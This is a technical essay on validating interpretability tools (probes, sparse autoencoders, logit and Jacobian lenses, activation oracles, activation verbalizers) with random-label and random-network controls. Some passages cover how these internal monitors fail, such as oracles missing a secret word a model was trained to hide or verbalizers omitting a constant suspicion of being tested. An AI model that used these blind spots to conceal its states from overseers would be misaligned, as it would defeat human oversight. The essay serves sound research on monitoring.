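Researchers fit probes and sparse autoencoders to a model's activations, and the fitting can introduce an answer that the model never computed. Beating a text-only predictor doesn't rule this out, because the probe may just be better at memorising than the baseline. To check, researchers repeat the fitting where there is nothing to find, usually on random labels or on a network with random weights. If the tool does nearly as well there, its original score is weak evidence about the model.

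### How a probe memorises

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability for each label:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A holds one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. Together they give each label a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts A and b until the probabilities fit the labels. A deeper probe adds hidden layers between the activation and the scores, so it can separate labels that a straight boundary can't.

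In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used both kinds of probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Each ELMo activation is a list of 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has 45 × 1,024 + 45 = 46,125 parameters. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million.

Even a linear probe can memorise a small dataset. If each activation holds d numbers, the probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to d + 1 examples, barring coincidences such as two identical activations. Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could fit 1,000 passages perfectly even if someone had labelled them "Spanish" or "Portuguese" by tossing a coin.

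Testing the probe on new examples exposes this kind of memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes almost always ranked the right answer in their top ten on the training examples, but 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time on test examples.

Testing on new examples won't expose a probe that has memorised words, because the same words appear in the test set. A probe that has memorised "perro" as Spanish will correctly label new Spanish passages about dogs, which will raise its test score.

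### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how much a probe could gain by memorising words. They gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence, in training and test alike. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. These have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by storing a tag for each word. The measure is

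selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 (before rounding) |

The deeper probes were a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but lost most of its selectivity. This shows that they had the capacity to memorise the real tags, but not that they did so. The linear probe's 97.2% accuracy is better evidence about ELMo, though its 71.2% on random tags is still a lot of memorising for the simplest probe in common use.

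Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help, whereas shrinking the hidden layers did. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the probe with one hidden layer still scored 97.2% on the real tags, while its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%.

A control task's random labels must be attached to something that appears in both the training and test sets. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of characters in a word, argues that control tasks don't apply to its experiments because no test word appears in the training set. That is correct, and computing selectivity in such cases can mislead. For some tasks, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used training and test sets with no word sequences in common. The control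 probe then did worse than guessing the average, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

The same paper found the opposite problem with a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. Depth depends more on the sentence than on the word, so a fixed random label for each word was easier to decode than the true depth, which made selectivity negative. Selectivity still rose steadily as the model trained, so a negative value does not show that the model lacks the property.

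### When the activations make memorising easier

Using the control task means assuming that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on the copy for the probe with hidden layers, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe, so it also depends on the activations. To recall a word's random tag, the probe first has to identify the word, and some activations make that easier than others.

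In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes predicted the real tags slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A difference in selectivity between layers or models may therefore only mean that words are easier to identify from one of them, so selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations.

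Tests with random labels and tests with random networks can rank methods in opposite orders. Li, Cotterell and Sachan proposed replacing the probe with a learned prefix, a set of artificial tokens that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. The prefix had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, at 19.8 compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network, it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. The prefix had therefore learned very little grammar by itself, and it was good at recalling random tags only when the underlying network was trained.

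### Counting the cost of a good score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a trained probe and then correct its mistakes. The total cost is

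L = (bits to describe the probe) − Σ log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

where p(y_i | h_i) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A label that the probe considers 50% likely costs one bit, and one that it considers 99% likely costs about 0.01 bits. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. A probe that memorises makes the sum small, but it takes many bits to describe.

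An easier version, the online code, avoids describing the probe. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels without any probe. She and Bob both train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain. With K possible labels, the cost is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it early and the later blocks are cheap.

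At ELMo's lowest layer, which holds one fixed entry per word, a large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity would be negative. The online code was 173 kilobits long for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, so the real tags were much easier to learn. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter code.

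Code length still depends on the activations. For the same random tags, it rose from 302 to 515 to 717 kilobits over ELMo's three layers, so the objection about word identity applies here too. A short code shows that the labels are easy to predict from the activations, but not whether the probe uses the intended property or a correlated one.

### Choosing labels to match the shortcut

Many current studies label a moment in the model's reasoning instead of a word, which gives the probe different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through 25 kinds of task. They copied the activation at each reasoning token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered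 correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

A linear probe predicted this label on new questions with an average score of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But earlier work had found that activations near the start of the reasoning recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore score well by detecting how far along the reasoning was and predicting the usual success rate at that point.

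Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

- The origin control gives each position in the reasoning one random label, the same for every question. Probes trained on these labels scored 0.62 and 0.60, so the activations do reveal something about position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the questions. The scores were 0.55 and 0.53.

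Subtracting the within-position scores leaves selectivities of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains little of the original result. All 50 probes beat this control, although Qwen's probe on questions about causes did so by only 0.04 and was already close to chance. The control accounts only for position, so a probe could still use other differences between chains at the same point in the reasoning, such as whether they have already written a number.

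*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied a similar control by swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs. One of its tasks was parity, which is whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of ones. Real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time and control probes between 49.8% and 50.2%, a gap too wide for memorising to be a serious explanation.

Random labels can't reveal that a probe has learned a real property other than the one it is named for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes fitted on examples where the true answer was also the prescribed one. More examples of the same kind can't show which of the two a probe has learned. When the true and prescribed answers later differed, a probe could fail even though the truth was still linearly recoverable from the activations. Researchers need test cases in which the possible targets differ, much as the text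 baselines needed sentences with the same words and different labels.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. If someone runs 1,000 independent tests on pure noise and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass.

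*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a randomly weighted BERT, an early transformer. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they correlated the main directions of variation in these averages with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

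The correlations are weak, and a standard correction would probably remove them. The probe's success owes less to chance, because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. "Awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The activations encode sentiment in the weak sense that a probe can decode it, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

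The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error.* The result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher tested many things without a correction.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for something the model encodes in a curved form.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
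- *Mismatch with the claim.* The researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by treating a concept that a probe can decode as one that the network computes.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Comparing a trained network with random ones helps most with the mismatch, because it shows how much a probe can decode from a network that has learned nothing. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and cites work in which even causal methods produced explanations for random networks.

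### Turning random networks into a test

The test that the paper proposes has three steps:

1. Fit the readout to the trained network and record its score.
2. Create N networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeat the whole procedure on each one.
3. Count how many random networks, k, score at least as high as the trained one.

The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring higher than all N random networks, so the p-value can't be lower than that. The minimum is 1/20 = 0.05 with 19 random networks and about 0.01 with 100. If one of the 19 ties with the trained network, the p-value doubles to 0.10. The p-value is the same whether the trained network wins narrowly or by a wide margin, so the researcher should also report the difference in scores.

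Testing several layers can require many more random networks. With 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, to about 0.0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks. Another option is to find the best layer of each network, trained or random, and compare only those best scores, which again requires only 19 random networks.

The experimenters used the test to compare the trained BERT with 100 random copies on 1,000 reviews. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. BERT may still represent sentiment. Single words reveal much of a film review's sentiment, so random networks do well and leave little room for improvement. The trained network's advantage over them also grew in the later layers. A better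 test would use a property that no single word reveals, such as the login states in the earlier experiment on Qwen.

### Which random network to use

Different kinds of randomization answer different questions, so a study has to report which one it used.

| What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights, including the stored entry for each token | Does the reading depend on training at all? |
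| All layers, keeping the trained token entries | Did the layers add anything to the word entries? |
| One block of layers | Does the reading depend on what that block learned? |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | Is the reading tied to particular neurons? |
| The amount of training, using an earlier checkpoint | When in training did the reading appear? |
| Only the labels | Does the probe find more than chance associations? |

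Keeping the token entries and randomizing the layers is the most useful control for testing the claim that a model inferred something. The dead salmon paper used it when probing Pythia-160m, a small open model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score was R², where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The stored entries for the name's tokens gave about 0.45 before any layer had run. Random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the gap was about 25 times the spread among the random networks. So the model's layers add something about geography, but much of what the probe read was already in the token entries. Someone comparing the probe only with guessing would have attributed all of it to the model's computation.

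Rotating the activations is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation by changing its weights. If Q is the rotation, A the probe's weights and h the activations, then Ah = (AQᵀ)(Qh). Rotation is a sensible control for claims about individual neurons, because those claims depend on the axes.

A probe can pass one of these tests, the comparison with a random network, without detecting the concept it is named for. Training makes almost every property of text easier to read from a language model's activations, so a trained network should beat a random one on many concepts unrelated to the question. A "Spanish" probe that actually detects football may pass because training made football easier to read.

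### Tools fitted without labels

Labels record what people know, which is a problem for anyone who wants to find out what a model knows. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search. Their method writes each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a probe whose outputs for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. For each question it minimises

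[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other term is zero only when either probability is zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Before fitting, the method normalises the activations for each answer to remove the obvious difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy this formula as well as truth does. For example, let p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question. The same construction works for every possible way of sorting the questions into two groups, so truth is non-identifiable from the score alone. The proof doesn't show that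 a linear probe can express all these rules on real activations, or that training would find them, so the team also ran experiments.

One experiment tested an unsupervised probe on film reviews, using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probe normally identified whether a review was positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. In a substantial number of 50 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two simpler unsupervised methods also sorted the prompts by that word.

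More natural distractors had the same effect. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism, but didn't give her opinion of the text itself. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct information was still in the activations.

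Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the review experiment a probe could succeed by checking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice. So we shouldn't conclude that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The experiments show that the methods follow whatever is most prominent, but not what that is.

Later methods have not solved the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that matched or beat human labels on some tasks. It failed in a test of its limits that defined good poems as those that mention the sun, since nothing would lead a model to that preference on its own. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every method it tested lost accuracy when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth. On political statements, nearly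 all of them tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt specified correctness.

A researcher can test any fitted readout with little effort by adding a random, irrelevant word to half of the inputs and checking whether the readout's answers track that word. If they do, the readout is unsafe to use on data whose prominent features nobody has checked. A readout that passes this test may still track a distractor that occurs naturally, such as political leaning.

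### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Written as a formula, a sparse autoencoder's approximation of an activation is

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here c is a constant, the d terms are the dictionary's directions, and the z terms are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. To name a direction, a language model writes a short explanation of it. Researchers then use another prompt to test whether the explanation predicts where the direction is active, and the result is called an auto-interpretability score.

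Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automated interpretability scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the team replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, which shows that it is possible to fail the test. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits earlier work where the score distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

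In the largest model with entirely random weights, one direction was strongest on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". The direction responded to this one token, which a random network can easily pass along. But the generated explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so a reader who saw only the explanation might have thought that the network had a concept of authority.

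Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each direction responds to. In trained models, but not in random networks, the directions became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. Some directions in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations. So the team claims only that a high average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that they find nothing in trained models.

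*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal autoencoders with three partly randomized versions, leaving the language model unchanged. One version kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values, another froze the part that determines which texts activate each direction, and the third let the directions move only a limited distance from where they started. Normal autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and these baselines scored 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for finding specified concepts, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour.

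In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction training pushed it toward. A random direction in the model they used would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline is therefore less random than it sounds and could have learned a good deal, so the frozen versions are the stricter comparison.

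The team's experiment on artificial data avoids this difficulty because they built the activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200, and the best recovered 43%. All four still reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary contains the directions the model uses. If a direction in the dictionary is labeled "Spanish", that label needs its own test on new Spanish and Portuguese passages.

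### What each control covers

| Control | What it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New test examples | Memorising single examples | Words or positions that recur in the test |
| Control task and selectivity | A probe that could score as well by memorising words | Properties that go with the label; unequal ease of identifying words |
| Description length | Good accuracy that takes a large probe or a lot of data | Properties that go with the label |
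| Shuffling labels within each position | Success from position alone | Other differences at the same position |
| Test cases where possible targets disagree | A known rival to the intended concept | Rivals nobody has thought of |
| Network with random weights | Readings that need no training | Other things the network learned in training |
| Planted distractor | A tool that follows any prominent feature | Distractors already in the data |
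| Autoencoder with random parts | Scores that don't require a learned dictionary | Whether a particular direction has the right name |

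## Checking readouts that answer in words

A probe predicts labels that somebody chose beforehand, so a researcher can shuffle the labels and see how far the probe's score falls. Lenses and verbalizers have no such labels. They produce words, which a person or another model then interprets. Each tool also produces some words more readily than others because of how it turns activations into text.

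### Three lenses, one formula

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A lens applies the same matrix to an earlier activation:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(M h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, norm rescales a list of numbers, and M translates the directions layer ℓ uses into those the last layer uses. The common lenses differ mainly in M.

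The logit lens leaves M out and treats h_ℓ as the last activation. This works near the end of the network, where few layers remain, but fails earlier because the layers store concepts in different directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a prompt whose answer, "red", required the model to identify the planet Mars first. The logit lens showed "Mars" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower 58% of the network.

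The tuned lens uses regression to fit M to the model's final prediction. On the same prompt, it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and "red" crowded out "Mars". In a contribution to Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda explains that a regression in effect predicts what the model will represent at the end from what it represents now, so it picks up associated concepts that later layers have yet to compute. If passages about croissants usually lead to a mention of Paris, a tuned lens may show "Paris" on a passage about a croissant in Ohio.

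The Jacobian lens measures effects instead of correlations. A Jacobian is a table of rates, in which each entry gives how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in h_ℓ changes slightly. The lens uses the average of these tables as its M:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The team averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles training data. A single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with how that one text uses the word, and averaging keeps the general part. But averaging can also cancel out effects that differ between contexts. If a direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens will not detect it.

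The team compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which the model must compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked that word higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. A version built from only ten prompts also beat both other lenses. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. These tests measure how often a lens finds a concept that is present, but not how often it lists one that is absent. The team also reports that at some positions they could not make sense of the top words.

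The difference between regression and effect is also smaller than it sounds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of a least-squares regression onto the average of the later final activations. The Jacobian lens's advantage must therefore come from non-Gaussian activations, from its different target (the tuned lens targets only the next token), or from both. In Qwen3-8B, this approximation was least accurate in the early layers. That fits the noisy readouts from the first third of Claude's layers, and it suggests that the lens may be failing there even if those layers contain something to read.

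Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pair a position with itself or a close neighbour, so the lens favours words the model is about to say. The others involve a few positions that affect much of the text or draw on much of it. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects made it better at finding intermediate concepts. Because the lens favours upcoming words, a simple precaution is to check whether the model writes a word a few tokens later before treating it as a hidden thought.

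### Concepts without a token

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction tied to one token. The J-space is the set of points formed by adding a few of these directions in positive amounts. "A few" usually means at most 25, because at a typical position, directions beyond about the first 25 explained no more than random directions would. The limit is needed because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so unrestricted combinations could reproduce any activation. With the limit, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

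The remaining 90% may include concepts that have no token of their own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should identify a black hole on the way to the answer, "event horizon". In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens showed "black" in eighth place. From that word alone, a reader who didn't know the answer couldn't tell that the concept was a black hole. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

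The proposed alternative, Concept Lens, gives the model the prompt and a high-ranking token such as "black" and has it complete the phrase. It then puts each candidate phrase into a fixed, unrelated text, records the activations the phrase produces there, and compares them with the original activation. Across five models and 2,400 prompts, the right phrase reached the top ten on 36.6% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and on 54.5% with another lens. The figure was 21.7% for an earlier method that needs a prepared list of phrases.

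The first step uses the prompt, though, so a good candidate may come from the text. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the right phrase 89.9% of the time. Only the second step tests the activation. A researcher can check that step by keeping the same candidates and substituting an activation from another prompt. "Black hole" should then rank lower.

A model's vocabulary also limits what a lens can find in it. Qwen's has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team noticed that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared over puns, crossword clues and lines of verse that looked like prose. A lens would probably miss the same state in a model with an English vocabulary, which has no such token. The tokens also appeared over gibberish, so they may mark confusion rather than an attempt to interpret the sentence.

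### Is the Jacobian lens circular?

The Claude experiments use the lens to argue for more than the presence of particular words. They argue that the states it picks out act much like the global workspace that some theorists describe in the brain. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to this in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. The argument goes roughly like this:

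1. To test a theory of consciousness, a researcher compares the states that the theory counts as conscious with the states that the subject's reports suggest are conscious.
2. If both come from the same source, they cannot disagree, so no result could count against the theory. Hoel calls this strict dependency.
3. The Jacobian lens selects states by their tendency to make the model produce words, and reports consist of words.
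4. Experiments based on the lens therefore cannot test whether reportable states form a workspace.

Hoel adds that the logit lens, which is even closer to simply asking for the output, recovers much of the same structure.

Hoel is largely right about reportability, and the team expected some link between the lens and verbal report by construction. The team replies that the same states turned out to have properties the definition does not mention. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 rising to first place, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper into the network, and 49 only in the final layers. A tendency to say numbers does not imply that they will appear in the order of the calculation, or that a model can break lines at the right column while the lens shows no line length, as happened in the earlier experiment. The team also changed these states directly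 and found that some tasks depended on them and others didn't.

One experiment avoids the lens altogether. The team took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input entry with a mixture of two countries, A and B. They used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences, raised the share α of country A from 0 to 1, and measured where the activation lay between the two pure cases. Written as a formula, this position is

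s = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, s rose roughly in step with α. From about 38% of the way through the network it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly in between, much as the late brain response to a barely audible vowel split into two levels. Lens readouts begin to make sense at about the same depth, and since s does not use the lens, the lens cannot have produced the switch.

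The Intrinsic Perspective offers a deflationary reading, in which the model commits to one interpretation because the experimenters gave it an ambiguous input. This describes the result fairly but doesn't explain why the commitment is abrupt or why it happens at that depth. The result therefore still supports the claim that something changes there, though it is much weaker evidence for a workspace like the brain's.

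The workspace's upper boundary is less well justified. The team treats the last layers as "motor" layers that prepare the output and excludes them from the workspace, but concedes that this judgement was "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel argues that without the exclusion, the workspace would be hard to distinguish from mere readiness to speak.

Hoel does accept that one finding was not entirely built in. The team compared the relative arrangement of word directions between each pair of layers, and in Sonnet 4.5 the layers fell into three sharp blocks. Because the lens calculates its directions separately for each layer, nothing forces neighbouring layers to match. But the team notes that the transitions were more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers exaggerated the sharpness. An outside analysis that Hoel cites found no sharp three-part structure in a range of open models.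 Nanda's team found similar but less distinct blocks in Qwen 3.6 27B, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. The sharp three-block structure may therefore be particular to Sonnet 4.5.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness and welfare raise a different concern in their contribution to Dehaene and colleagues. The lens selects directions that have a large effect on the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too, even if each works through its own mechanism. They don't think this makes the findings trivial. They accept that the model has a set of privileged representations but are less sure that these form one connected system.

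Their concern applies to a measurement of how strongly the next layer amplifies each direction. In the middle layers, the lens's directions were amplified about ten times as strongly as random ones, while the output directions of single neurons were amplified about as much as random ones. Neither comparison group was chosen for its influence on the output. A fairer comparison would use directions that affect the output as much as the lens's directions do, but spread the effect over many unrelated words.

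Nanda's team built its own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and replicated the core claims. Effects on verbal report were weak but positive, and instructions to think of a concept worked moderately well. The tests with words in other languages and with typos succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the team made mistakes in the replication. Nanda recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses but considers it less useful for confirming them, and he expects it to produce many false positives.

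That seems the right way to use the lens on a single reading, and it doesn't require settling the dispute over workspaces first. But the lens is defined partly by the model's readiness to say a word, so a word in the readout is poor evidence for anything beyond that readiness, such as that the model inferred the concept or uses it.

### Models that read activations

The simplest verbalizer, Patchscopes, needs no training. The researcher takes an activation from one prompt, inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt that asks for a description, and lets the model continue the text. The continuation depends on the words the model tends to produce as well as on the activation. Gong and colleagues cite work in which familiar word associations overrode the inserted information.

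An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that has been trained further to answer questions about activations. It receives one activation per token of the original text and a question such as "What is the hidden word?" Because the training rewards particular answers, it can also teach the oracle what to leave out.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested this with copies of Qwen3-8B that had learned to play Taboo. Each copy gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from three sources: the original model, the copy with the word they would later test, and copies with other words.

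| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copies with other secret words | 71% | 86% |
| The copy with the tested word | 35% | 51% |

Surprisingly, oracles trained on the "leaf" copy were the worst at reading it. About half of their answers were neither the secret word nor close to it, compared with 1% for the oracle trained on the original model. The gap was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word, but training on the matching copy gave no reliable advantage there either.

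The activations contained the word, since the first oracle read it from them. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that a probe could decode the word inside the failing oracles, and traced the failure to the middle and later layers, where an oracle turns its input into an answer. Plausibly, the secret word was present throughout training and so never helped distinguish one answer from another. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to name a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Before relying on a negative answer, a researcher should plant a known concept in the model and check that the oracle can name it.

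### What rebuilding an activation guarantees

Natural language autoencoders, the verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, need no questions and no answer key. Training adjusts the verbalizer, which writes a description z, and the reconstructor R, which rebuilds the activation h from it, to reduce the error:

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a tool that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy:

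fraction explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Their trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. A score that high means the description carries a good deal of information about the activation in a form the reconstructor can use, but the description may still be false.

First, the error formula doesn't require the words to have their ordinary meaning, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team starts with copies of the original model, teaches the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude wrote of the text, and penalises it for drifting away from readable language. The summaries bias the verbalizer towards describing the passage. Learning to imitate them yields a score of 0.3 to 0.4 even before the main training.

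A false detail can also improve the reconstruction. If a passage mentions a dynasty, a description that names the wrong king from that dynasty probably brings the reconstructor closer to the right activation than one that names no king. In the team's poem example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read only a request for a rhyming couplet and a first line about a man who grabs a carrot. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model did end the couplet with "rabbit". But the description also quoted a heading, a request to fix the poem and a remark about a white jacket, none of which were in the prompt.

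The team therefore looks for themes and for claims that recur over neighbouring tokens, which it found more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and can prompt the same wrong guess, so recurrence is not independent confirmation. A better approach is to measure the error rate. Many claims in a description are about the passage itself, so a researcher can check them against it and report what share is false. Claims about unspoken states, such as a suspicion of being tested, cannot be checked this way, and their error rate may be higher or lower.

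Finally, a description can score well and still omit something important. A score of 0.8 leaves out a fifth of the variation, and the J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a description could omit everything a lens would show and still score well. Anything that is the same in every activation is even easier to omit, because the formula subtracts it as part of h̄ and the reconstructor's final learned constant can supply it without any text. If a model were always suspicious, for example, training would not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the failing oracles are a reason to test for it.

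### How many words appear by chance

Suppose a lens shows the top 10 words at each of 25 layers for each of 320 tokens. That makes 8,000 cells and 80,000 places for a word to appear. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and every word is equally likely, the expected number of appearances of any one word is

8,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 0.8

If the cells are independent, the chance that the word appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8,000, or about 55%. Few investigators look for only one word. Someone checking whether a model is being deceptive might accept any of 50 related words, such as "fake", "secret", "trick" or "hiding". At the same rate per word, a readout that contains no information would produce 50 × 0.8 = 40 matches on average.

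| What counts as a hit | Expected hits by chance |
|---|---|
| One word, top 10, all 8,000 cells | 0.8 |
| Any of 50 words, top 10, all 8,000 cells | 40 |
| Any of 50 words, first place only, all 8,000 cells | 4 |
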